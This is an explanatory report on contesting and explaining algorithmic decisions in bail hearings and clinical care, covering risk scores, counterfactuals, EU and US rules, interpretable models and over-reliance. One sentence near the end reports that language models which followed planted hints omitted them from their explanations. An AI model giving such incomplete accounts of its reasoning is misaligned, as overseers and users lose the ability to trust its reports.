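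The defendant only has to prove that the charge isn't his, perhaps with fingerprints or a date of birth, and show that the corrected record produces a different recommendation. The county can't easily reject this argument, because it would have to deny that its own tool gives the right answer when the facts are right. But he can't use the argument to show that the tool itself is unfair, because the argument depends on the tool being right when the facts are.

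An ordinary explanation may not lead the defendant to the error. A list of contributions would put the pending charge at the top with 3 points, and he might realise that he has no such charge. But the list would look the same if the charge were his. A counterfactual program might instead report, correctly, that he would have scored 4 and avoided the recommendation if he were 23, without mentioning the charge.

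A defendant needs the list of entries and a way to recalculate the score. PSA reports show the entries, and anybody can look up the points. Loomis could check his answers, but only the company could recalculate his score. Freiesleben and colleagues propose "what-if access," which would let a person submit a limited number of alternative inputs to the model and see the results. The company wouldn't have to reveal how the model works.

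Recalculating also shows when an error doesn't affect the recommendation. If the county recommended bail for scores of 3 or higher, correcting the man's score from 5 to 3 wouldn't change his recommendation. He could tell the judge that his score was lower, but he couldn't claim that the policy supported a different decision.

Even when the recommendation changes, the judge may reply that she would have set bail anyway. Loomis lost partly because the sentencing judge had other grounds for the sentence. A defendant can answer such a claim only if the judge has recorded how the score affected her decision, as Abrahamson wanted judges to do. Dancy and Zalnieriute interviewed judges and lawyers for *AI and Transparency in Judicial Decision Making* (2026) and concluded that relying on predictive tools is not always compatible with the transparency that courts owe the public.

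### Conflicting models and missing facts

The model's estimate may be wrong even if the record is accurate. Disagreement with other models that are just as good can be evidence of this. Developers make many arbitrary choices when they train a model, such as the random numbers they start from, and different choices can produce models that are equally accurate overall but disagree about particular people. Freiesleben and colleagues call this predictive multiplicity.

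Suppose a company trains 100 models in the same way, and for one defendant 70 of them favour detention and 30 favour release. If the facts support detention, 30 models are wrong. If they support release, 70 are wrong. So a model picked at random has at least a 30% chance of being wrong about him. In general,

chance of error ≥ the smaller of the two shares.

The defendant can use this only if the company has no good reason to think its chosen model is better than the rest. Since the smaller share can't exceed half, the bound alone can't show that a decision is more likely to be wrong than right. The bound could still matter to a judge who wants to be confident before sending someone to jail. She would learn that the software's answer depended partly on chance, which no explanation of the chosen model would reveal.

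The third kind of evidence consists of facts the model doesn't use. Suppose the man with the PSA score has just started a job, and his sister has promised to drive him to court. Neither fact is among the nine factors. He can accept that his score is correct for those factors and still argue that the judge would decide differently if she considered everything. Freiesleben and colleagues call this overruling evidence and think it provides the strongest grounds for reversal, because it comes closest to showing what he would actually do.

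They support this with the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's principle that beliefs should rest on all the available evidence. They also prove that adding more facts never increases the expected number of wrong decisions if predictions make the best possible use of the available facts. Real predictions don't use the facts this well. No model includes the sister's promise, so the defendant has to argue about how much it should count, and the judge has to estimate this without help from the software.

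Courts have more practice at this than banks do, because judges routinely hear both sides. But a judge who wrongly thinks the score already reflects employment may give a defendant's new job too little weight.

### Can counterfactuals help after all?

Wachter and colleagues expected counterfactuals to help people contest decisions by showing which facts had affected the result, so that someone could see which fact was worth disputing. If the man in the bail example had seen "without the pending charge, there would have been no recommendation", he would have found the error at once.

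Huang and Grote also argue that counterfactuals are easy to produce, don't require access to a model's internal workings, and can be understood without knowing statistics. Psychologists find that children learn between the ages of five and twelve to reason about how the past might have gone differently. A defendant may therefore learn more from a one-sentence counterfactual than from a page of SHAP values.

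Even so, Huang and Grote conclude that the usual kind of counterfactual is a poor way to find errors in data or computation. The program that generates it searches for a small change that alters the output, without information about which entries are false. With 137 variables, there may be many such changes, and the defendant will see only a few.

Their solution would let the person affected query the model a limited number of times with counterfactuals he chooses himself. This is close to what-if access, and to the queries about age and arrests that Deeks suggested for judges, so the disagreement is mostly about who asks the question. The man knows that the pending charge isn't his, so he would remove it first, while a program might never try that change.

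A defendant has to suspect that an entry in his file is wrong before he can test it. If he doesn't know what the file contains, he can waste all his queries on correct entries, so he also needs to see the file.

### Evidence from court cases

*Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) makes a similar argument about legal rights. A person who learns that his "risk score was 0.73" has received an explanation of sorts, but he can't check the number or produce evidence against it. Stewart proposes a right to test a system with altered inputs before going to court, when people may not have a lawyer and can't yet force the other side to disclose documents.

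Stewart collected 168 legal cases about algorithms in 19 countries to see whether access to evidence matters. The cases came from areas including criminal justice, employment, housing and credit. Access could mean seeing the system's inputs and logic, or seeing only enough outputs to infer a pattern.

| Access to evidence | Won | Lost | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 45 | 6 | 1 |
| Partial | 56 | 2 | 30 |
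| None | 1 | 10 | 17 |

Among the resolved cases, challengers won 93% of the time when they had some access and 9% when they had none. The six losses with full access all involved online platforms that American law shields from liability, so evidence could not have changed the outcomes.

Stewart warns that these figures don't show that access causes success. People with strong cases are more likely to sue, and to find lawyers who can obtain evidence. Only 11 cases without access had ended, so a few more wins among the 17 open ones would change the comparison considerably. Stewart also did all the coding alone. In borderline cases, Stewart recorded partial access if challengers could make a specific, testable claim and no access if they had only a general complaint, so the measure of access partly reflects the strength of the case.

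In one successful case, the American agency that enforces employment discrimination law obtained a $365,000 settlement from iTutorGroup, whose hiring software rejected older applicants. The agency could establish this by comparing results across many applicants. Loomis couldn't look for a similar pattern because he had only his own report.

Evidence alone is also not enough. Stewart lists other ways a challenge can fail: there may be nowhere to bring it, no standard for deciding it, or no correction after it succeeds. Rudin and colleagues described people who discovered errors in their COMPAS scores after the decision and had no way to use that evidence. A first bail hearing may last only a few minutes, so a defendant who finds the false charge that evening needs a way to return to the judge.

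## What do laws and regulators require?

Loomis had no legal right to learn how COMPAS weighed his answers. European law gives people a right to some explanation of automated decisions, and American law gives suppliers of medical software an incentive to show doctors the basis for its advice. These rules specify who must explain what to whom, but give little guidance on how to check that an explanation is faithful to the model.

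### The GDPR and a €10 phone contract

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main privacy law. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions for decisions that a contract requires, the law authorises, or the person has explicitly agreed to. An organisation that relies on a contract or on consent must still let the person ask for human intervention, give their own view and contest the decision. Articles 13 to 15 also require it to provide "meaningful information about the logic involved".

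The word "solely" seems to exclude decision support, because a doctor or judge makes the final decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) narrowed this exclusion in 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company. As the law firm Arthur Cox explains in *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, producing a score counts as an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to make or end a contract.

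If courts extended this reasoning to hospitals, a ward that treated every patient the software flagged might be covered, but one that dismissed most alerts might not. The GDPR doesn't cover how police and courts handle criminal cases, which fall under a separate EU directive.

The CJEU set out what "meaningful information" means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because Dun & Bradstreet's automated assessment rated her a poor credit risk. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain facts about her "equal weighting", and sent her a score that contradicted the decision by suggesting her credit was very good.

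The Court held that she had a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Neither a mathematical formula nor a description of every step would be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The company can't refuse to explain a system on the grounds that it is complicated. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far a change in her data would have led to a different result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation.

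The words "actually applied" come closer to requiring faithfulness than anything else in these rules. If the real assessment did not use equal weighting, Dun & Bradstreet must explain the assessment it did use, even if an account based on equal weighting sounds sensible. But the Court did not say how to determine which procedure the company applied.

An expert appointed by the Vienna court that referred the case had proposed a way to do this. The company would disclose the woman's data, the formula and the value she received for each factor. It would also list scores it had produced with the same formula in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check its explanation against them. The CJEU did not adopt these disclosures as a minimum. She has a separate right to check that her own data are correct, but checking them wouldn't show her whether the explanation is faithful.

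The list would have included other people's data, and the formula may be a trade secret. Under the ruling, a company that objects to disclosure on either ground must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. A judge might therefore see a formula that is withheld from the person affected. National law can't automatically deny access whenever a trade secret is involved, as Austrian law generally did.

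### The EU AI Act after the July 2026 amendments

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets extra requirements for systems it classes as high-risk. Some systems are high-risk because they are used for purposes listed in Annex III, including several in policing and the courts. Others, including many medical devices, are high-risk because they fall under product safety laws listed in Annex I.

Articles 13 and 14 of the AI Act mainly concern the supplier. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the amended text. Article 13 requires the supplier to make the system transparent enough that the hospital or court using it can interpret its output, and to provide instructions that cover its accuracy and limits. Article 14 requires the supplier to design the system so that people can oversee it, which includes being aware that they may rely on it too much and being able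 to override its output. Neither article clearly requires an explanation of each output. The instructions must describe the system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output, but only "where applicable".

Under Article 86 of the *EU AI Act*, a person affected by a decision can ask the organisation that made it for a clear explanation of the part an AI system played and the main elements of the decision. This applies when the organisation based the decision on the output of a system listed in Annex III, and the decision significantly affects the person in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

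Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, the right to an explanation in Article 86 of the EU AI Act doesn't depend on the decision being solely automated. But it doesn't cover systems that are high-risk only because they are medical devices. If software missed a patient's sepsis, the patient would probably have no right to an explanation unless the software also counted as emergency triage, which is listed in Annex III.

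*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed some of these duties. FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) lists the old and new dates for high-risk systems and shows that the Act's general starting date did not change.

| Provision | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Articles 13 and 14, for uses in Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
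| Articles 13 and 14, for products under Annex I | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Article 86 | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 |

Article 86 kept its original start date because the amendments postponed a different part of the Act. It is formally in force, but the rules that define a high-risk system don't apply until December 2027. The Act also exempts high-risk systems that are already on the market when those rules start, unless their design later changes significantly. Suppliers and users of systems intended for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply. Read literally, these provisions exempt every high-risk system in use today, so someone who invoked Article 86 now might get no explanation. A court could read them differently.

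Articles 13 and 14 may never apply to most medical software. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed removing medical devices from the Act's high-risk requirements, though the Commission could add specific rules later, according to the Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine*. The July amendments made a similar change only for machinery. The European Parliament is due to vote in December 2026 on the revision of the medical device rules, according to Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026).

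### When American decision support is not a medical device

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that counts as a medical device, and can require suppliers to get its clearance or approval before selling it. Since the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, decision support for health professionals has been exempt if it meets four criteria. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), issued on 29 January, gives the agency's current interpretation, which isn't legally binding. To be exempt, software must:

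1. not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from diagnostic or monitoring equipment;
2. display or analyse medical information, such as a patient's record or a clinical guideline;
3. support or provide recommendations to a professional, without replacing or directing her judgment;
4. enable her to independently review the basis for the recommendations, so that she doesn't rely primarily on them.

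Only the fourth criterion concerns explanation. Software must meet all four to avoid being classed as a device, so a program that reads X-rays is a device even if its heat maps explain its results well.

To meet the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends that suppliers state whom the software is for, what information it uses, and how they developed and tested it. With each recommendation, the software should also give the professional the relevant facts about the patient and identify any missing data. The FDA expects a plain-language account of the basis for the recommendation even if the software is complex or proprietary.

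One of the FDA's examples is a program that suggests what to do after a mammogram. The supplier tells doctors that it trained the program on 100,000 cases from 10 sites and summarises the program's performance. The program still fails the fourth criterion because doctors can't see exactly which information it uses, whether the cases resemble their own patients, or which "key variables" influenced the recommendation.

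A program that ranks treatments for depression fails partly because it doesn't show the warnings on each drug's label. In the antidepressant trial, such a warning might have helped the clinicians who were advised to prescribe venlafaxine to a patient with heart disease.

The FDA also thinks that a professional making an urgent decision is unlikely to have time to review the basis for a recommendation, so software for such decisions can't meet the fourth criterion. For example, the FDA doesn't intend to enforce its device rules against a program that estimates a patient's future risk of heart trouble from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. If the same program predicted heart trouble in the next 24 hours, the FDA would regulate it as a device.

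Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support CDS software guidance* (2026) notes that the guidance doesn't define when a decision is "time critical". But the FDA's list of devices specifically includes software that detects sepsis and alerts a professional.

### Process and outcome in British guidance

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, divides explanations into two kinds in *What goes into an explanation?* A process-based explanation shows that an organisation followed good practice in designing and using its system. An outcome-based explanation gives, in everyday language, the reasons for a particular decision.

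For a sepsis alert, a process-based explanation would show how often the model was right at this hospital, and an outcome-based explanation would show that high lactate raised this patient's score. The distinction matters because a good process can still produce an error in one case, such as the false pending charge. The ICO also recommends explaining which data went into a decision and where they came from, which could help a defendant find such an error.

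When a person makes a decision with help from AI, the ICO says the organisation must also make clear how and why that person reached the decision. Even a faithful account of the model can't do this, because it doesn't cover what the doctor or judge did with the output.

The guidance suggests that organisations ask whether their explanation tools give "meaningful and accurate information" about the system's logic. This is a question about faithfulness, but organisations have to answer it themselves.

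### What would satisfy these rules?

| Rule | Who explains to whom | Does it ask for a faithful account of the model? |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15 | Organisation to the person affected | Yes, of the procedure "actually applied" |
| AI Act, Article 13 | Supplier to the hospital or court | Not expressly |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Hospital or court to the person affected | Not expressly |
| FDA, fourth criterion | Supplier to the clinician | Partly: the inputs and key variables |
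| ICO guidance | Organisation to the person affected | Yes, as a question to ask itself |

Suppose a European court used the Public Safety Assessment for the 21-year-old man with the false pending charge, and that Article 86 applied. (It is doubtful that a fixed table of points would count as AI under the Act.) The court could give him a short statement:

*The tool put your risk of a new arrest at 5 out of 6, which led to a recommendation of cash bail. The judge followed it because of your pending charge and the court date you missed.*

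This describes the tool's role and the main elements of the decision, so it seems to satisfy Article 86. The court could write much the same statement about a COMPAS score without knowing how the company had calculated it. Article 86 doesn't clearly require the reasons for the score, though a strict judge might hold that the main elements include them.

The standard in the Dun & Bradstreet ruling would require more. The court would need to list the facts it used about him, show in simple terms how they led to a 5, and perhaps add that he would have scored 3 without the pending charge. This is easy with the PSA, and the explanation is faithful because it repeats the actual arithmetic. With an opaque model, somebody would have to choose an explanation method and show that its output described the procedure "actually applied".

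No document could bring the sepsis alert within the FDA's exemption, because the decision is urgent. But suppose the supplier sold a separate program that suggested follow-up care for patients who had recovered from sepsis and were about to go home. It might meet the fourth criterion with a document that covered:

- which patients and professionals the program is for, and that it is not for emergencies;
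- the facts it used about this patient, with dates, and anything missing from her record;
- the guideline or patient data behind its advice, and how well it performed in tests on different groups;
- how this patient's facts led to these suggestions.

If the program applied a published guideline, the last item could be the matching rule, much as MYCIN printed its rules. If it used a complicated model, the supplier would probably list the key variables, but the guidance doesn't say how to identify them.

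In the two-sign sepsis model, SHAP and removing one sign at a time gave different numbers, but both ranked lactate first, so either list might satisfy the guidance. A list from the conditional version of SHAP might also satisfy it, even if the list credited a variable the model never uses. A doctor couldn't detect that error from the list, and the guidance doesn't call for the supplier to run a deletion test or any other test of faithfulness.

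The FDA says some developers may need usability testing to show that they meet the criterion. Such testing would show whether doctors can understand and use the list of variables, but not whether the list is faithful.

Testing whether an explanation is faithful usually requires access to the model. The July 2026 amendments to the AI Act allow the EU's AI Office to order access to the systems it supervises and explanations of them. An inspector with that access could change an input and see whether the output changed as the supplier's explanation implied. The law permits this test but doesn't define which result would count as a failure.

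### When a doctor disagrees with the AI

If a patient is harmed, an American doctor may have to justify her decision to a jury, and disagreeing with the AI may count against her. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes a study in *NEJM AI* led by Michael Bernstein of Brown University. Mock jurors considered two invented cases in which a radiologist had missed something on a CT scan. One patient had a brain bleed and suffered permanent brain damage, and the other died of lung cancer.

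When the AI had flagged the condition that the radiologist missed, 72.9% of jurors sided with the patient in the brain bleed case and 78.7% in the cancer case. Fewer jurors sided with the patient when the AI had also missed the condition, but Bettelheim doesn't give those percentages, so the size of the difference is unclear. Jurors were less likely to rule against the radiologist if they learned the AI's error rate.

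The AI was right in both cases, so they don't show how jurors would treat a doctor who harmed a patient by following wrong advice. Real trials also involve expert witnesses and long arguments, and there are few precedents on how AI affects malpractice liability. Still, a doctor who expects jurors to blame her for rejecting the software's advice has a reason to follow it even when she thinks it is wrong. Bernstein worries that doctors will order unnecessary scans to protect themselves.

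The findings suggest that a doctor who overrules the AI should record what the software flagged, what she checked and why she disagreed. Bernstein and colleagues also found that double-checking the AI's results could reduce the risk of liability, so she should record any second look at the scan. The hospital should keep figures on how often the software is wrong about its own patients, since a jury may hear the case years later, after the supplier has replaced the model.

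An explanation that points to something specific makes this note easier to write. If the AI marks a bright spot as a bleed, the radiologist can record that she looked at it and saw a harmless calcium deposit, whereas a score alone gives her no specific finding to answer. The hospital should also save the explanation exactly as she saw it, because some methods may produce a different one if run again later. LIME, for example, alters its copies of a case at random.

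These notes take time. At the threshold Wong and colleagues tested, the sepsis model flagged roughly three to seven visits without sepsis for every one with sepsis. If a doctor spent two minutes explaining each dismissal, she would spend 6 to 14 minutes writing for every true case the model flagged.

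## Is an explanation needed, or a simpler model, or better testing?

Hospitals and courts could avoid many problems with post-hoc explanations by not depending on them. They could use only models people can read, or they could accept opaque models that do well in trials. They could also limit opaque models to tasks where the doctor or judge can still give her own reasons for the decision. Each policy suits some decisions better than others.

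### Models that people can read

In making the case for interpretable models, Rudin argues that if an explanation matched an opaque model in every case, the court could use the explanation instead of the model. Any other explanation is sometimes wrong about the model. One that agrees with the model for 90% of defendants is wrong for the other 10%, and a judge can't tell which group a particular defendant is in.

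This argument works best against explanations that try to imitate the whole model. A narrower statement can be true without reproducing the model. "With normal lactate there would have been no alert" is true of the patient with two signs, although nobody could work out all four risks from it. But the theorems on local explanations show that such a statement may reveal little about other patients. So a weaker version of Rudin's conclusion seems right: if a readable model predicts just as well, there is little reason to use an opaque one and then try to explain it.

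For predicting reoffending, such models exist. Rudin gives a list of rules that a program called CORELS found in records from Broward County, Florida. It predicts an arrest within two years for:

- men aged 18 to 20;
- people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences;
- anyone with more than three prior offences.

For everyone else, it predicts no arrest. CORELS looks for the list that minimises

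share of wrong predictions + λ × number of rules

where λ is the price of adding a rule. If λ is 0.005, CORELS adds a rule only if it corrects at least five predictions per thousand. With that setting, according to *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (2017), CORELS lists were right 66.5% of the time on average and COMPAS was right 66.0% of the time.

The 21-year-old man with one conviction could apply these rules himself. They predict no arrest, unless the court counts the false pending charge as a second prior offence. He could also see that the first rule treats men and women differently. Loomis objected to the use of sex in COMPAS but could not find out how much it affected his score.

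Matching COMPAS is a modest achievement, since both tools are wrong about one defendant in three. They also wrongly predict reoffending more often for black defendants than for white ones. A readable model can be as inaccurate and unequal as an opaque one, though its faults are easier to find.

*In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2020) reports a broader comparison, using data from Florida and Kentucky. The researchers predicted six categories of crime over two periods, six months and two years, and opaque models did not do significantly better than interpretable ones on any of the 12 resulting problems. Several interpretable models were more accurate than both COMPAS and the Public Safety Assessment. But models trained in one state tended to do worse in the other, so Wang and colleagues recommend training them locally and updating them.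 A county that uses an interpretable score still has to test whether it works for its own population.

### Why a simple model can be as accurate

Many people assume that a more accurate model must be harder to understand. Rudin points out that DARPA's announcement of its explainable AI programme illustrated this assumption with a graph that had no data behind it.

Noise in the data may explain why the trade-off is often absent. Researchers call the models that predict about equally well on a dataset its Rashomon set. Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023) showed in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* that with noisier data, the Rashomon set makes up a larger share of the models under consideration. Complicated models easily fit chance patterns in noisy data, so analysts restrict themselves to simpler models, and a larger share of these perform about equally well. Rearrest is noisy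 because it depends partly on things no criminal record contains, such as whether a police officer happened to be nearby.

The theory holds only if simple models can approximate the complicated ones well enough, as *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) explains. They often can when the data is in tables. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) reports that a single decision tree, about five questions deep, can often perform about as well as a boosted model, which combines many trees. Epic's current sepsis model also combines many trees, so it would be worth testing a single small tree against it.

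*On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) suggests a way to guess in advance whether a search for a simpler model will succeed. Its hypothesis is that if several very different methods perform well on the same data, a simpler model may also perform well.

Readability can even improve accuracy. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the methods differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. The team gained more by reading the models to find mistakes in the data and then correcting them.

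Rudin considers two laws. One would forbid an opaque model for certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performs equally well. The other would only require suppliers to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task. The second seems easier to justify because it bans nothing and would show a hospital how much accuracy it gains by accepting an opaque model.

If a court replaced COMPAS with an equally accurate readable model, such as the CORELS rules, the number of mistakes would stay about the same, but some of them would affect different people.

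### Repairing a pneumonia model

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) explains what happened to the model that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as low-risk. The model came from a mid-1990s project to predict which patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others at home. On one dataset, a neural network scored 0.86 for ranking patients by risk and logistic regression scored 0.77, where guessing would score 0.5.

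A separate system that learned readable rules had learned that asthma lowered the risk of death, and the researchers assumed that the neural network had learned this too. They knew several ways to correct it, such as retraining the network without asthma patients, but they couldn't find out what else the network had learned. If pregnant women had also received especially aggressive care, for example, it might have recommended sending them home. So the researchers chose logistic regression, even though it was less accurate.

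Caruana and colleagues later returned to the problem with a type of model that is both flexible and readable:

risk score = constant + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Each fᵢ is a curve that shows how one input affects the score, and each fᵢⱼ is a heat map for a pair of inputs. In the two-sign sepsis model, the heat map would show the interaction between lactate and age. The researchers trained their model on 9,847 pneumonia patients and tested it on 4,352 others. It scored 0.857, slightly better than the 0.846 scored by a random forest, an opaque method that combines many decision trees.

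The new model also learned that asthma lowered risk, but this time the researchers could see it on a graph. A doctor could delete the graph or redraw it so that asthma raised the score. Caruana and colleagues suspected the same problem with chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, which also appeared to protect patients.

Deleting one graph may not be enough. Wheezing is a separate input, and the model could still rate some asthma patients as low-risk because they wheeze. The repair also depends on a doctor noticing the problem. Any doctor knows asthma is dangerous in a patient with pneumonia, but might approve a false curve for blood sodium because it looked reasonable.

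The full model has 56 graphs and heat maps, which may be manageable for a team spending a week on it but not for a doctor at the bedside. *To explain or not to explain?* (Amann, Vetter and colleagues, 2022) cites evidence that people can be worse at noticing a model's errors when it is transparent, perhaps because they have too much information to process. *No silver bullet* argues that even models labelled "interpretable" need explanations.

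### Images and language

An X-ray has no short list of meaningful inputs like age and prior offences, so it is much harder to build a readable model for it. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) describes neural networks that compare a new image with stored examples and are as accurate as unrestricted networks. A radiologist could look at the examples the network matched to her patient's scan, but she couldn't follow how it calculated the similarity, so the network is only partly readable. Language models that are easier to trace would have to be impractically large.

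*The Algorithmic Explainability “Bait and Switch”* (Babic and Cohen, 2023) calls post-hoc explanations "fool's gold" because they may not give the real reasons for a decision. Babic and Cohen prefer interpretable models where they are suitable, but say that in medicine and elsewhere this can mean using a less accurate model. They want lawmakers to face that choice openly.

Requiring a readable model may harm some patients. *Interpretable machine learning for genomics* cites an argument that doctors must use whatever technology gives the best health outcomes on average, even if it is opaque. If an opaque model finds tumours that every readable model misses, a hospital that uses only readable models will leave some cancers undiagnosed.

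### Relying on trials

Doctors already use treatments that nobody fully understands. They prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain. The philosopher Alex John London used this fact in 2019 to argue that accuracy should come before explainability. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, describes his argument and a related one by Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma, who think a doctor can be justified in trusting a chemotherapy dose because it comes from a reliable system, even if she can't follow the calculation.

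For Durán and Jongsma, a program is reliable only if it does well on tests and experts have reason to think that its output is a sensible basis for the decision. A program that predicts criminality from photographs of faces would fail the second requirement however well it did on tests, because experts don't regard the shape of a face as evidence of criminality.

The Swedish MASAI trial of breast cancer screening shows what this approach can achieve. It randomised more than 100,000 women to AI-supported reading or the standard procedure, in which two radiologists read every scan (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*). Screening found 80.5% of cancers with AI support and 73.8% without it, according to HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer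 Rate*. In both groups, 98.5% of women without cancer got a correct result. An earlier analysis found that the software reduced radiologists' reading work by 44%, according to ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers*.

The radiologists in the AI group had more information than a statement that the software was accurate. The software gave every scan a score from 1 to 10. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* explains that one radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The software also gave radiologists decision support as they read, and they could examine the images themselves. The trial tested these elements together, so it can't show whether the benefit came from the sorting or the decision support. It also didn't test whether an explanation would have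 helped further.

This is strong evidence for using that software in that way. The comparison with drugs is weaker for a model that a hospital adopts from elsewhere, because a tablet contains the same chemical in every hospital, while a model's performance may depend on local equipment. *Ethical Implications of the Use of Language Analysis Technologies* describes a pneumonia model that did well at first and then badly on X-rays from elsewhere. It had learned to recognise the X-ray machine in an intensive care unit, where most patients were at high risk. Rudin says that an interpretable model, or even an explanation, would have revealed the problem, although in this case testing at other sites exposed it.

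Testing on past records would not have caught the asthma error. Asthma patients in those records died less often, so a model that rated them low-risk would have scored better than one a doctor had corrected. A trial that let the model decide who went home could have revealed the error, but only by putting asthma patients in danger.

Testing the model alone can also overstate how much it will help. Amann and colleagues describe software in Copenhagen that listens to emergency calls and alerts the dispatcher to a possible cardiac arrest. On past calls, it recognised cardiac arrests faster than dispatchers and missed fewer of them. But in a randomised trial, dispatchers with the software did not recognise significantly more cases than dispatchers without it, because they rarely acted properly on the alerts. Amann and colleagues suggest that false alarms and the lack of any explanation may have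 made the dispatchers distrust it.

A more accurate AI can even make people careless. Buijsman describes an experiment in which 181 recruiters assessed job candidates with help from AI. Recruiters whose AI was right 85% of the time put in less effort and did worse than those whose AI was right 75% of the time. A hospital that wants to rely on trials therefore needs to test doctors using the software, and to repeat the trials when the software or its use changes substantially.

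### What an average leaves out

Even a good trial gives the doctor only the AI's average accuracy, but she has to decide about one patient. Suppose an AI is right for 95% of 900 ordinary patients and 45% of 100 unusual ones, such as people with a rare blood disorder. It is right for 900 of the 1,000 patients. A doctor who is right 80% of the time with both groups would do better to follow the AI every time than to ignore it. But if she followed it for the ordinary patients and used her own judgment for the others, she would be right for 935 patients (855 + 80).

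She can't tell from the 90% figure when to do this. An explanation might not help either, because the AI's reasons could be equally convincing in both groups. In this example, she needs to know which group the patient belongs to and how well the AI does in that group.

Accuracy may also measure only part of what matters. *When is accuracy off-target?* (McCradden, 2021) illustrates this with the antidepressant trial. The imaginary software's advice was based only on how likely the patient was to stop taking a drug. A doctor also has to consider side effects, cost and what the patient wants, so she might reasonably prescribe a drug that the study counted as wrong. McCradden suggests keeping the software's single criterion separate from the doctor's overall judgment.

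### Decisions that a person can explain without the AI

Buijsman would let hospitals use opaque AI as long as a person can explain the final decision without referring to the AI. This rules out many systems whose output is nearly the same as the decision, such as a sepsis alert or a cash bail recommendation, because the person only approves or rejects the output.

One alternative system for sepsis suggests diagnoses to consider and tests that would reduce the uncertainty. The doctor orders the tests, makes the diagnosis from the results, and can justify her decision with a lactate level and a blood culture, even if no one understands the software.

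Buijsman also describes a health insurer whose software automatically pays claims with high enough scores. Employees assess the remaining claims without its help, so anyone whose claim is rejected can get reasons from a person. A court could similarly release everyone with a low risk score and have a judge hear the other cases without seeing the scores.

That would suit a court less well than an insurer. Nobody is likely to appeal against a payment, but a victim may object to a release and want to know why it was granted. The judge would also know that the software had not cleared the defendant for release, and might hold this against him even without seeing his score.

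More generally, software can shape a person's reasoning without appearing in her explanation. Suppose the sepsis system never suggests a test for a blood clot in the lung, and the doctor doesn't think of it. Her reasons for diagnosing sepsis may be honest and medically sound, but they won't include why she overlooked the clot. The language models that followed planted hints had a similar gap in their explanations. In experiments for a doctoral thesis, Zelun Tony Zhang found that people were especially likely to over-rely on AI recommendations when decisions were difficult and after they had used the AI repeatedly.

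Hospitals can prevent some of this influence by hiding the AI's output. In the ScreenTrustCAD study, software read mammograms alongside two radiologists who couldn't see its results, so it couldn't influence their first readings. As *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains, scans with a high enough risk score went to a group discussion even if neither radiologist had flagged them. But when only the software had flagged a scan, the group still had to decide whether to trust an opaque model.

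Software can also affect a decision by determining how much human attention a patient gets. In *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, the software version used in the MASAI trial gave the top score of 10 to 87.1% of cancers found by screening, but to only 45.0% of those diagnosed between screenings. Under the trial's rules, only one radiologist would have read the scans of most women in the second group. A second radiologist might have missed the cancer too. Still, the radiologist who read the scan could explain her own reading to such a woman, but not why the software gave the scan a score that called for only one reading.

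Hospitals could measure how much a system shapes doctors' reasoning by giving the same cases to doctors with and without the system's suggestions, then comparing the diagnoses they considered and the tests they ordered. If doctors with the system considered fewer diagnoses, their ability to explain the final decision would offer little reassurance.

### Telling people when the AI is reliable

Software could show how likely the AI's answer is to be right, instead of explaining how the AI reached it. The simplest way is to state the AI's overall accuracy, but people don't adjust much to that number. In one experiment that Buijsman describes, people agreed with a model 81% of the time when told it was 95% accurate, and 75% of the time when told it was 60% accurate.

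In *Beyond Confidence Scores*, Gurney, Behzad and colleagues (2026) compared five ways to present an AI's performance in a study of 272 people. Showing participants how the AI had performed on similar past cases improved their decisions, especially when the AI was confident but wrong, while stating its overall accuracy did not. Participants did not say they understood the system any better, so people may be able to use AI well without feeling that they understand it. The study's abstract doesn't describe the participants as clinicians, so the result may not apply in a hospital.

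This approach needs a good definition of "similar". A broad definition brings back the problem with averages, while a narrow one leaves few cases. If the AI was right in 8 of the 10 most similar cases, its true accuracy for such patients could plausibly be from about 50% to 94%. If it was right in 40 of the 50 most similar cases, the range narrows to about 67% to 89%, but the additional patients may be less like this one.

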